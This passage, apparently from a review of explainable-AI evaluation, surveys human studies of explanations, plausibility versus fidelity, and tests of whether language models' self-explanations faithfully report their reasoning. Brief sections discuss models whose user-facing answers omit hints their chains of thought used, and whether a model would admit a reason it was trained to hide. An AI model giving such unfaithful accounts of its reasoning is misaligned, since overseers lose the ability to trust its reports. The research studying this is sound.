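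It is easy to run these tests badly. A LIME explanation displays the model's predicted probability, so anyone who sees it next to the case they have to predict can read off the answer. And if the model is usually right, people can score well by giving the right answer themselves, without understanding the model at all. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to avoid both problems. Their forward test had four steps:

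1. Participants study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the same new cases again.

The score is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4, so each person serves as their own control. The model was wrong on half the cases, so always giving the true answer would yield only 50% accuracy. In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the model's prediction half the time.

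Thirty-two students, all with some background in computing or statistics, gave 2,166 responses. They predicted the outputs of two models, one that classified movie reviews as positive or negative and another that used census data to classify people as earning more or less than $50,000. The researchers tested five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, *prototype*, *decision boundary* and *composite*. The prototype model classifies a case by its similarity to a stored example and shows that example. The decision boundary method shows a series of edits that would flip the prediction. The composite shows the other four together. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

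| Explanation | Reviews | Income data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchors | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 comparisons, we would expect about one such result by chance even if no explanation helped anyone. The estimates are also imprecise. LIME's true benefit on the income data could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. So the study is weak evidence about which methods work.

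Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, but in the forward test people also saw the examples a second time, which might have helped by itself. This would make the explanations look better than they are, so it can't explain the disappointing results. Forgetting might explain them, since participants couldn't consult the examples while making predictions, and some said it was hard to remember what they had learned.

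In one of the failures, the model had classified a review as positive, and Anchors gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that prediction. Participants had to say whether the prediction changed for an altered review, which replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", among other changes. The rule couldn't help them because it doesn't cover reviews without that word. Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

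Participants also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The composite had some of the highest ratings but no clear benefit. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that participants did better on the counterfactual test when they rated the explanation highly. A rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 points, so a modest relationship is still possible.

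*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses this design, testing people before and after they see a language model's explanations of its own behavior. Human studies are hard to scale up, so some researchers now replace the participants with language models, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation.

### Catching the model's mistakes

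*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it goes wrong. In four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, participants used a model to help them estimate apartment prices in one New York neighborhood. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. All four versions gave the same predictions on nearly every apartment, so any difference in behavior had to come from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group estimated prices without a model.

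In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box. On ordinary apartments, the model's estimates were more accurate than people's adjusted ones, so following the model more closely would have helped.

To test error detection, the researchers used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same result.

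In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. This let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move toward the model's answer:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the final estimate. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.75. People gave the simple, transparent model no more weight than the complicated black box. This time, though, people who saw the coefficients were no worse at correcting mistakes.

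The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, and that people had noticed it when they priced the apartment themselves first. In the fourth experiment, they warned some of the 800 participants that an apartment was unusual. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the model less than those who didn't, but this difference essentially disappeared among participants who had been warned.

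Anchoring is a serious source of bias in such tests. In the first two experiments, people had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price, so those who understood the model best started from the most inflated number. The effect remained when the fourth experiment removed this step, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation. The other weakness is that the conclusion about errors rests on a few apartments that the researchers chose or invented, judged by people who don't price apartments for a living.

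Transparency hindered people who were trying to price an apartment, but it helped those looking for flaws in the model. The researchers knew which apartments the model would misprice because they could read its coefficient for bathrooms, so this result is not a case against transparent models.

### When the task changes

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin et al., 2020) tested whether simulation results carry over to real decisions. Participants saw photos of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly for 75% of the plates. It explained its answers with either four photos of similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognized.

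One group did a proxy task, predicting the AI's answer. Another group did the real task, giving their own answer with the AI's help. After exclusions, the first experiment had 183 people and the second had 102.

| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
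| Real task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have been misled in two ways. Its accuracy scores showed no difference between the explanations, but on the real task people were much better at rejecting the AI's mistakes when the explanation showed similar plates. People also preferred the similar plates on the proxy task, but on the real task they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, which left them worse at catching errors.

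Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when deciding about a plate of food, they can skip it and accept the recommendation. Consistent with this, in a small follow-up where 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them attend to the explanations, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as people had on the proxy task.

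Explanations helped overall. People were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% when it only gave recommendations, and 74% when it also explained them. But they could have been right 75% of the time by always agreeing with the AI. The comparison groups were small, with 18 people who had no AI and 19 who had no explanations. However, the researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

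### Better decisions

If an explanation is meant to improve decisions, the most relevant comparison is between people who see the model's prediction with an explanation and people who see only the prediction. Researchers have sometimes left out the second group. For example, Scott Lundberg and colleagues found that five anesthesiologists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen better with a model's predictions and explanations than with neither, but the predictions alone might have accounted for the entire improvement.

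Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues make this criticism in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024). They studied three professional fraud analysts reviewing real purchases from an online merchant. In an earlier study, the same analysts had made more accurate decisions when given explanations. But half of the purchases in that study were fraudulent, the analysts could only approve or decline them, and every mistake counted the same.

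The new study used the actual fraud rate of 15% and let analysts escalate doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. It also measured mistakes in money:

$$\text{regret} = 1 - \frac{\text{revenue realized}}{\text{revenue possible}}$$

The researchers assumed that blocking a legitimate $100 purchase costs the merchant $80, because the customer may give up on the purchase and perhaps on the store, and that approving a fraudulent one costs $300. Analysts reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" named random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds on the purchase's timestamp.

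| What analysts saw | Regret | Seconds per decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 9.5% | 79 | 77% |
| Data and model's score | 8.9% | 51 | 82% |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 82% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 81% |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 83% |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 83% |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 81% |

None of the explanations significantly reduced regret compared with the model's score alone. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for trees, slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per decision. The score raised accuracy, so it would have looked successful if the study had measured only accuracy. But it did not clearly reduce regret, because analysts blocked fewer legitimate purchases but still missed about as many frauds.

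The analysts felt more confident with real explanations than with the score alone, and less confident with the placebos. Their confidence ratings could therefore be used to tell relevant explanations from irrelevant ones, but the relevant explanations didn't improve their decisions.

With only three analysts, the study couldn't assign different people to different conditions. Everyone saw the data first, then the score, then SHAP, then the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Practice may therefore account for some of the speed-up from the score, and SHAP may have looked slow partly because it was the first explanation they saw. The order is less likely to have hidden a benefit of the explanations, because practice should have helped the later conditions. Still, the study found no evidence that explanations help, which is weaker than showing that they don't.

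In *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, Chen and Talwalkar (2023) describe a similar result in matching papers to peer reviewers. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods found them helpful, but they made worse decisions than people who saw only the model's scores. Decisions did improve with a tool that highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, without trying to explain the model. For this task, information about the papers seems to have been more useful than information about the model.

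To save experts' time, Chen and Talwalkar suggest first training models to do the task, then recruiting people to test only the most promising explanations. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) compares such models' results with human results, including Hase and Bansal's.

### Do the results hold for other people and tasks?

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm that explanations help on some tasks and not others. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyzes two earlier experiments, in which explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but barely helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. According to the paper, an explanation can improve a decision only if it adds information the person lacks, and these explanations added little to what people could already work out about a text's sentiment. It recommends first testing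 people without explanations to find out what information they lack.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that the best form of help depended strongly on the task. Explanations written by a language model worked best for logical reasoning in words. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

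Even the same type of explanation can have opposite effects. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, examples made people better at rejecting the AI's mistakes. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a stock-trading study in which, when the AI was confident, examples made people more likely to follow its mistakes than other explanations did. This may be because most people can tell churros from sweet potato fries, but can't easily tell whether two stocks are alike. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many contradictions in the field arise because researchers don't understand the tasks well enough.

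The audience matters for the same reason. A list of the features behind a loan refusal might be new to an applicant but obvious to a loan officer. Experience matters too, and as the fraud analysts pointed out, they get feedback and improve at work but not in the experiment. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of people working with AI, includes ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task.

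The findings on reading effort may generalize better, since new concepts slowed people down in every task and setting that Lage and colleagues tested. But they don't show whether the effort is worthwhile, so a lender would still have to test its explanations on its own loan officers as they make their usual decisions.

### Why global explanations are hardest to test

A person can mark the wolf in an image by drawing a box around it, but can't annotate a model's overall behavior in a comparable way. Yang and colleagues point out that judging a global explanation requires understanding the entire task, and that such explanations often contain too much information to evaluate in a reasonable time. Researchers can simplify the task or show only the most important features, but then they are testing a different task or a less complete explanation.

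Simulation tests also work less well for global explanations, because they sample only a few cases. Suppose a surrogate tree for the German Credit forest has a branch that applies to one applicant in 100. A random test of 32 applicants, the most that Hase and Bansal asked about in one round, has a 72% chance of including nobody from that branch. A loan officer could therefore answer every question correctly and still misunderstand the branch.

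In experiments, people have only managed to use very small global explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people an entire model, but it had at most eight features. In their first two experiments, of the four groups that had a model, the group that saw all eight coefficients was the worst at predicting the model's output and made the least accurate price estimates.

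## Can an explanation persuade people without being true to the model?

When people rate an explanation, nobody checks it against the model, so a false explanation can score as well as a true one. Herman (2017) argues in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* that human evaluation can even favor the false one. People understand a model better and trust it more when it fits their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, an explanation that matches them can score higher than one that accurately describes the model. For example, the German Credit forest counts a missing checking account in an applicant's favor, but loan officers would probably find an explanation more convincing if it listed the missing account as a mark against the applicant.

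Herman also expects the bias to accumulate as researchers publish the methods that do best in human evaluations and others build on them without knowing how much of their success came from matching users' expectations.

The proposed remedy is to produce explanations in two steps. An engineer might first fit a decision tree 40 levels deep, without trying to make it readable, and then cut it to 10 levels for human readers. Herman calls the first kind of explanation *descriptive*, because it is as faithful as its format allows, and the second *persuasive*, because it gives up some fidelity to suit its audience. If the deep tree agrees with the model on 97% of cases and the short one on 88% (made-up numbers), anyone can see that making the tree readable lowered its fidelity by nine percentage points. Researchers also need to involve people only in the second step.

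### Should people judge fidelity at all?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers should keep human judgment out of fidelity tests. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, they can't supply correct explanations to compare it with. Their approval measures plausibility rather than fidelity.

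Mistaking a persuasive explanation for a faithful one could do serious harm. Suppose a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation describes how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. An implausible one would at least make the judge wary.

They are also suspicious of models whose builders call them inherently interpretable. For example, researchers treated attention weights as a built-in explanation of language models until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the models' reasoning.

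A faithful explanation isn't useful if people can't understand it. A 40-level tree may be very faithful, but it won't help a loan officer. Pinto and Paquette argue in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* that a useful explanation must be at least minimally faithful and intelligible. They add that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, which seems wrong. "The model called it a wolf because of the snow" is a strange reason, but anyone can understand it. They also say that a faithful but implausible explanation is evidence of a problem with the model, and people can only notice that problem if they understand the explanation.

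Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, propose testing explanations by measuring what people can correctly do with them, such as interpreting them accurately and knowing when to override the model or ask for a review. They say fidelity still matters, because it isn't safe to act on an unfaithful explanation. They also point out that whether people approve of an explanation depends on their expertise. Technical terms in an explanation of a diagnosis may impress a layperson, while a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed.

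### Hiding race from legal experts

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested whether a false explanation could win experts' trust. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. The model was a readable set of if-then rules, so they could show it to experts in law and criminal justice and ask whether they trusted it. They also produced a second set of rules that imitated the model's decisions without mentioning race or gender, but included features that experts expected to see, such as previous time in jail and failures to appear in court.

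Experts were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the second set of rules instead of the model's real rules, so at most about one expert in ten trusted it after seeing the real ones. Experts objected to race and gender when they saw them, but the explanation left both out.

The usual fidelity test for surrogates might not have caught the problem either, since other features can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every output of a model and still be misleading in this way.

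They also prove a more general result, for cases where other features reveal race and gender only approximately. Let $B$ be the model and $E$ the best readable explanation of it, and let $L$ be the share of cases on which two sets of decisions differ. Let $\varepsilon_R$ be the smallest disagreement with $B$ that a model without the forbidden features can achieve, and let $\varepsilon_A$ be the extra error from keeping those features out of the explanation of that cleaned-up model. The resulting explanation, $E_+$, satisfies

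$$L(E_+, B) \le L(E, B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

The term $\varepsilon_R$ appears twice because the proof goes from the original model to the cleaned-up one and back. In a hypothetical example, if the best honest explanation disagrees with the model on 5% of cases, $\varepsilon_R$ is 1% and $\varepsilon_A$ is zero, then an explanation that hides race and gender disagrees on at most 7%. It therefore agrees with the model on at least 93% of cases, so anyone who requires only 90% agreement would accept it.

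### Persuasive arguments for wrong answers

Language models make persuasive text easy to produce. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) took 100 common-sense questions from two datasets, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, and chose one right and one wrong answer to each. They had GPT-4o write one argument for and one against every answer. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. The argument for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is private, and the argument against it was that many people share one.

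The researchers collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible the answers were, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), and compared them with earlier ratings of the same answers shown without arguments.

| Answer | No argument | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, Social IQA | 4.1 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Wrong, Social IQA | 2.3 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Right, CommonsenseQA | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
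| Wrong, CommonsenseQA | 2.4 | 2.9 | 2.0 |

Arguing for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but arguing for a right answer lowered its rating. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is plausible, people infer that it is only plausible. When every answer came with a supporting argument, the gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers shrank from nearly two points to about one, so people became worse at telling them apart.

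The experiment shows that one model can argue persuasively for and against the same answer. At most one of these arguments could be the reason for the answer the model would have given, so their persuasiveness is a poor guide to which one, if either, is faithful. But the arguments weren't explanations of the model's own answers, so the experiment can't show whether people accept unfaithful explanations.

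*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) measured trust among 205 participants. Each saw 40 questions with an AI's answer and an explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based it on. They named the explanation in about 65% of cases.

| Basis of trust | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
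|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |

When people relied on the explanation, their trust was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right. This doesn't show that reading explanations made them worse judges, because people who knew the answer would naturally cite their own knowledge. There was also no group without explanations, so we can't tell how much trust the explanations added. The researchers had removed the least convincing explanations beforehand, which probably made wrong answers look better than they usually would. And 4.5 is only slightly above the middle of the scale, so participants were hardly won over. What the study does show is that a trust rating based on an explanation said little about whether the answer deserved trust. (AI judges have a similar weakness, even when they can answer the questions themselves, according to *A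 Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026).)

An explanation can also be faithful when the model's answer is wrong, as in the case of the classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. Of these three experiments, only the one on bail directly tested whether people trust an explanation that misrepresents the model.

### True explanations can mislead too

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that in earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and the two together 75%. When the AI is that much more accurate, anything that makes people agree with it more often will look helpful.

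In studies with 1,626 people, participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. People with the AI's help were more accurate than either people or the AI alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over simply showing the AI's confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

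The overall accuracy hides this effect. If an AI is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise people's accuracy by 2 points when it is right but lower it by 8 when it is wrong, the net change is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 8 = 0. (These numbers are made up, but Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern of gains and losses.)

In a pilot study, the explanations highlighted words according to the weights of a simple linear model, so they should have been fairly faithful. They still led people to accept more wrong answers. Highlighting the evidence for both possible answers reduced this problem, but people did better overall when they saw only the evidence for the AI's answer. The main study included a version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, but this didn't significantly improve accuracy either.

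People can also read too much into a true explanation. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people explanations of a decision tree and a logistic regression. Both models were simple enough that the explanations were certain to be accurate. Participants judged one statement about something the explanation conveyed and one about something it left open.

A *counterfactual* explanation, for instance, gives the smallest change that would alter a decision, such as shortening a loan to 36 months. The length of the loan may not have been the biggest factor in the model's decision, but a reader could easily assume that it was.

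People best understood the lists of important features and the pictures of how the model divides up cases, but they also drew the most unfounded conclusions from them. A comprehension test limited to what the explanations conveyed would therefore have favored the two most misleading kinds. Participants who misread what an explanation left open were more confident than those who recognized its limits. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg discuss the related problem that highlighted words can be faithful to the model but fail as an explanation because people interpret them differently.

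### Does training for one criterion improve the other?

The difference between plausibility and fidelity would matter less in practice if the two tended to rise together. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* tested whether they do by training image classifiers to give more plausible explanations. The researchers pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a shortcut that helped to identify the type of clothing: a colored square in the corner, a matching background or a tint over the whole image. In the strongest version, the shortcut was correct for 95% of the training images.

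Of the two approaches compared, one changed the training images, for example by adding copies that showed only the clothing. The other left the images alone but penalized the model when its heatmap highlighted areas outside the clothing.

| Approach | Best average gain in accuracy without a reliable shortcut | Main effect on heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the images | 4.8 points | Modest gains in plausibility |
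| Constraining the heatmaps | 1.6 points | Up to 14 points more of the heatmap's weight on the clothing |

Neither approach reliably improved fidelity, which the researchers measured with a perturbation test. In one case, where the shortcut was the square, training with both approaches together made the model more accurate when the square was no longer a reliable clue and better at classifying the clothing alone. Its heatmaps also moved toward the clothing, but its fidelity scores fell for all the explanation methods tested.

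The researchers think the heatmaps changed more than the model did. The model still relied partly on the square, but the new heatmaps showed this less. The original heatmaps could be very faithful because they marked the square. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it.

The fidelity test may account for some of the drop, because training on partly masked images might have changed how the model responded when the test removed pixels. Altering the pixels in a second way led to similar overall conclusions but doesn't rule this out. Fidelity also improved more often in the other type of network tested, especially where it had started low. The experiment therefore shows that a gain in plausibility or fidelity is weak evidence of a gain in the other, but not that the two conflict.

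There is less evidence about training in the opposite direction. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) trained language models to make their explanations more consistent with their decisions. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations, and the average plausibility score barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3. The scores had almost no room to rise, but they show that readers can find explanations highly plausible even before this training.

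### Which human measures reward persuasion?

Ratings are the measure most likely to miss that a persuasive explanation isn't true to the model, because raters can't see the model and judge only how the explanation looks. Asking people which of two explanations they prefer has the same weakness.

**Trust** can be a misleading measure because people can trust a model for bad reasons, as the legal experts did. It is more informative when the evaluator compares trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. In Fan and colleagues' study, that difference was 1.29 points for people who relied on their own knowledge and 0.06 for people who relied on the explanation.

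Agreement with human annotation can be high even when an explanation is not true to the model, because it measures only plausibility. Developers can also train for agreement directly, which can raise the score more than it changes how the model decides.

**Predicting the model** is a test less affected by persuasion, because the model's own output determines whether an answer is correct. A false explanation will usually lead people to wrong predictions, however persuasive it is. Pinto and Paquette therefore treat prediction as a test of both fidelity and intelligibility. But a low score doesn't show which of the two was missing, and a high score can be misleading if the test uses only ordinary cases. Someone who learned the bail rules that left out race could predict most of the model's decisions, because the rules imitate it closely. To expose the omission, the evaluator should change only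 the defendant's race and ask people whether the model's decision changes, since the rules imply that it never does.

**Testing whether people catch the model's errors** is also less exposed to this problem, because an explanation that persuades people to accept wrong answers lowers the score. The evaluator has to report results separately for cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Otherwise, gains when the model is right can hide losses when it is wrong.

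An explanation can help people catch errors without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. But an engineer who tried to fix the model by studying the highlighted words would be wasting their time, because the system picks those words at random.

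## How do the criteria apply to explanations that a language model writes?

A language model wrote applicant 18's letter, but a random forest had made the decision. A lender could also use a language model to both make the decision and explain it. The explanation would then be a *self-explanation*, because it came from the same model as the decision.

Suppose the model refuses a loan and writes, "The loan is very long for someone with so little in the bank." SHAP would give the loan's length and the balance a number each, but readers can't tell from this sentence which feature matters more, or whether changing only one would get the loan approved. The evaluator has to work out what the sentence implies before testing it.

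If an explanation names particular words, the evaluator can still test it by deleting them. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) tested two small models this way. Each model classified short texts by sentiment and named the most important word in each, then classified the texts again in a new session with that word blanked out. If a model calls "I hate waking up early" negative because of "hate", its answer should change when the word is gone. The answer changed for only 12% of one model's explanations and 14% of the other's.

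These figures are low partly because most texts probably had no one-word explanation that could pass. The researchers searched each text for the word whose removal lowered the model's confidence most, and removing it changed the answer only about a third of the time. Training the models to name the words found by this search raised their scores to 30% and 26%.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think deletion tests are poorly suited to language models for other reasons. A model may still call a review negative after every emotional word is deleted, because it relies on what it learned in training. Removing a comma or rerunning the same prompt can change its answer, and asking for an explanation can affect it too. Before attributing a change to the deleted words, an evaluator at least needs to know how often the answer changes when the prompt stays the same.

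*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests whole concepts instead of words. The evaluator changes one concept in the question, such as a patient's age, and measures the effect on the answer. The evaluator then compares this effect with how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. A faithful model often cites concepts with large effects and rarely cites the others.

Making a self-explanation more plausible can make it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) had models edit a text so that their own answer would change. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompting the models with a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to the reasons people gave, but less likely to change the model's answer.

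### The reasoning and the explanation are different texts

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. The user may see only the answer and its explanation, which can differ a lot from the chain of thought.

One way to compare a model's chain of thought with its answer is to put a misleading hint in the question and check which text mentions it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a test of 12 reasoning models in which 87.5% of the chains of thought contained words related to the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers shown to users. Keyword matching is crude, but the gap is large. Someone who read only the answers would usually not have learned about the hint.

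### Can an explanation help someone predict the model?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose a fidelity test that works for any text. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Human simulation studies rest on the same idea, but here other language models make the predictions:

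1. The model being tested answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a similar case from the same dataset, such as a patient who differs only in age.
3. A second model, the *predictor*, sees both cases and the first answer, and predicts how the tested model will answer the second question.
4. The predictor makes another prediction, this time with the explanation.
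5. The tested model answers the second question, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is called *Normalized Simulatability Gain* (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 0.30, which means the explanations removed 30% of the errors. A score of 1 means predictors made no errors with the explanations, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse. Dividing by the room for improvement lets researchers compare easy-to-predict models with hard-to-predict ones. But if predictors are right 98% of the time without explanations, a few lucky guesses can change the score a lot.

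Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets cover topics such as diabetes, income and whether an employee will quit, and the seventh consists of dilemmas about whom a vehicle should hit. In the first six, the two cases in a pair differ in at most two features. Both are real cases rather than automated edits, which can produce medically impossible patients. Five predictors judged every pair, and the researchers averaged their accuracy.

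The table shows five of the 18 models. The last column gives the share of pairs on which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
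| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Every model's explanations helped on average, with NSGs from 11% to 37%. Very small models did worst, but above a modest size, NSG showed no clear trend. The subject mattered more. Averaged over all models, NSG was 43% for diabetes and only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations were misleading (−30%).

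Some of the remaining errors occur because the model answers the same question differently on different runs, which no explanation could make perfectly predictable. Always predicting Qwen 3 32B's most common answer to each question would give an NSG of 78%. Its explanations achieved 36%, so inconsistency accounts for only part of the shortfall.

In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could do nothing and let four men die, or swerve and kill four women. It did nothing and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. The men died both times, which suggests that the stated principle didn't determine its choice.

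Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors are wrong after reading it, and report that this happened 5% to 15% of the time. The label is a little strong, because the count doesn't exclude pairs that all five would have gotten wrong without the explanation, and there are probably some of these.

The researchers also gave predictors the Qwen 3 models' chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. The chains of thought were over five times as long but helped the predictors less. So although a chain of thought may be more likely to mention a hint, readers may learn less from it about what the model will do next.

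### Does a better prediction reveal the real reasons?

An explanation could help a predictor without describing how the model decided. For example, predictors without explanations predicted too often that the model would change its answer. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 18%. Mayne and colleagues correctly count this as explanations correcting errors, but any confident argument for the first answer might also have made the predictor less inclined to expect a change.

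They tested this possibility by replacing each explanation with one that a model from a different family had written for the same answer. The outside model had no access to the tested model's reasoning, so its explanations could match that reasoning only by coincidence or because the two models reason in similar ways.

| Family of the tested model | NSG, own explanations | NSG, outside explanations |
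|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every family, models' own explanations scored higher than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. But the other models' explanations provided about nine tenths of the benefit, so most of an NSG score is weak evidence that a model has reported its own reasoning. Nor is it evidence that the report is false, since models trained on similar text may well decide for similar reasons.

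The evidence for self-knowledge is the remaining gap of roughly two to four percentage points. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would quit. GPT-5.2 stressed that the employee had joined recently, while Claude cited a combination of factors, including low pay and a junior position. The two models disagreed about a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. All five predictors got the second case right when they had the tested model's own explanation and wrong when they had the other model's.

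Mayne and colleagues take the gap as evidence that models have privileged access to their own decision-making. It appeared even in the Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer. But a model might not need to observe its own reasoning to have this advantage. If it associates short service with quitting, that association could shape both its answers and its explanations. This distinction hardly matters for predicting what the model will do, but it is important to an auditor who wants to know whether the model would admit to a reason it had been trained to hide. The researchers say they tested only settings where models had no clear incentive to misreport.

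### Explanations of agents

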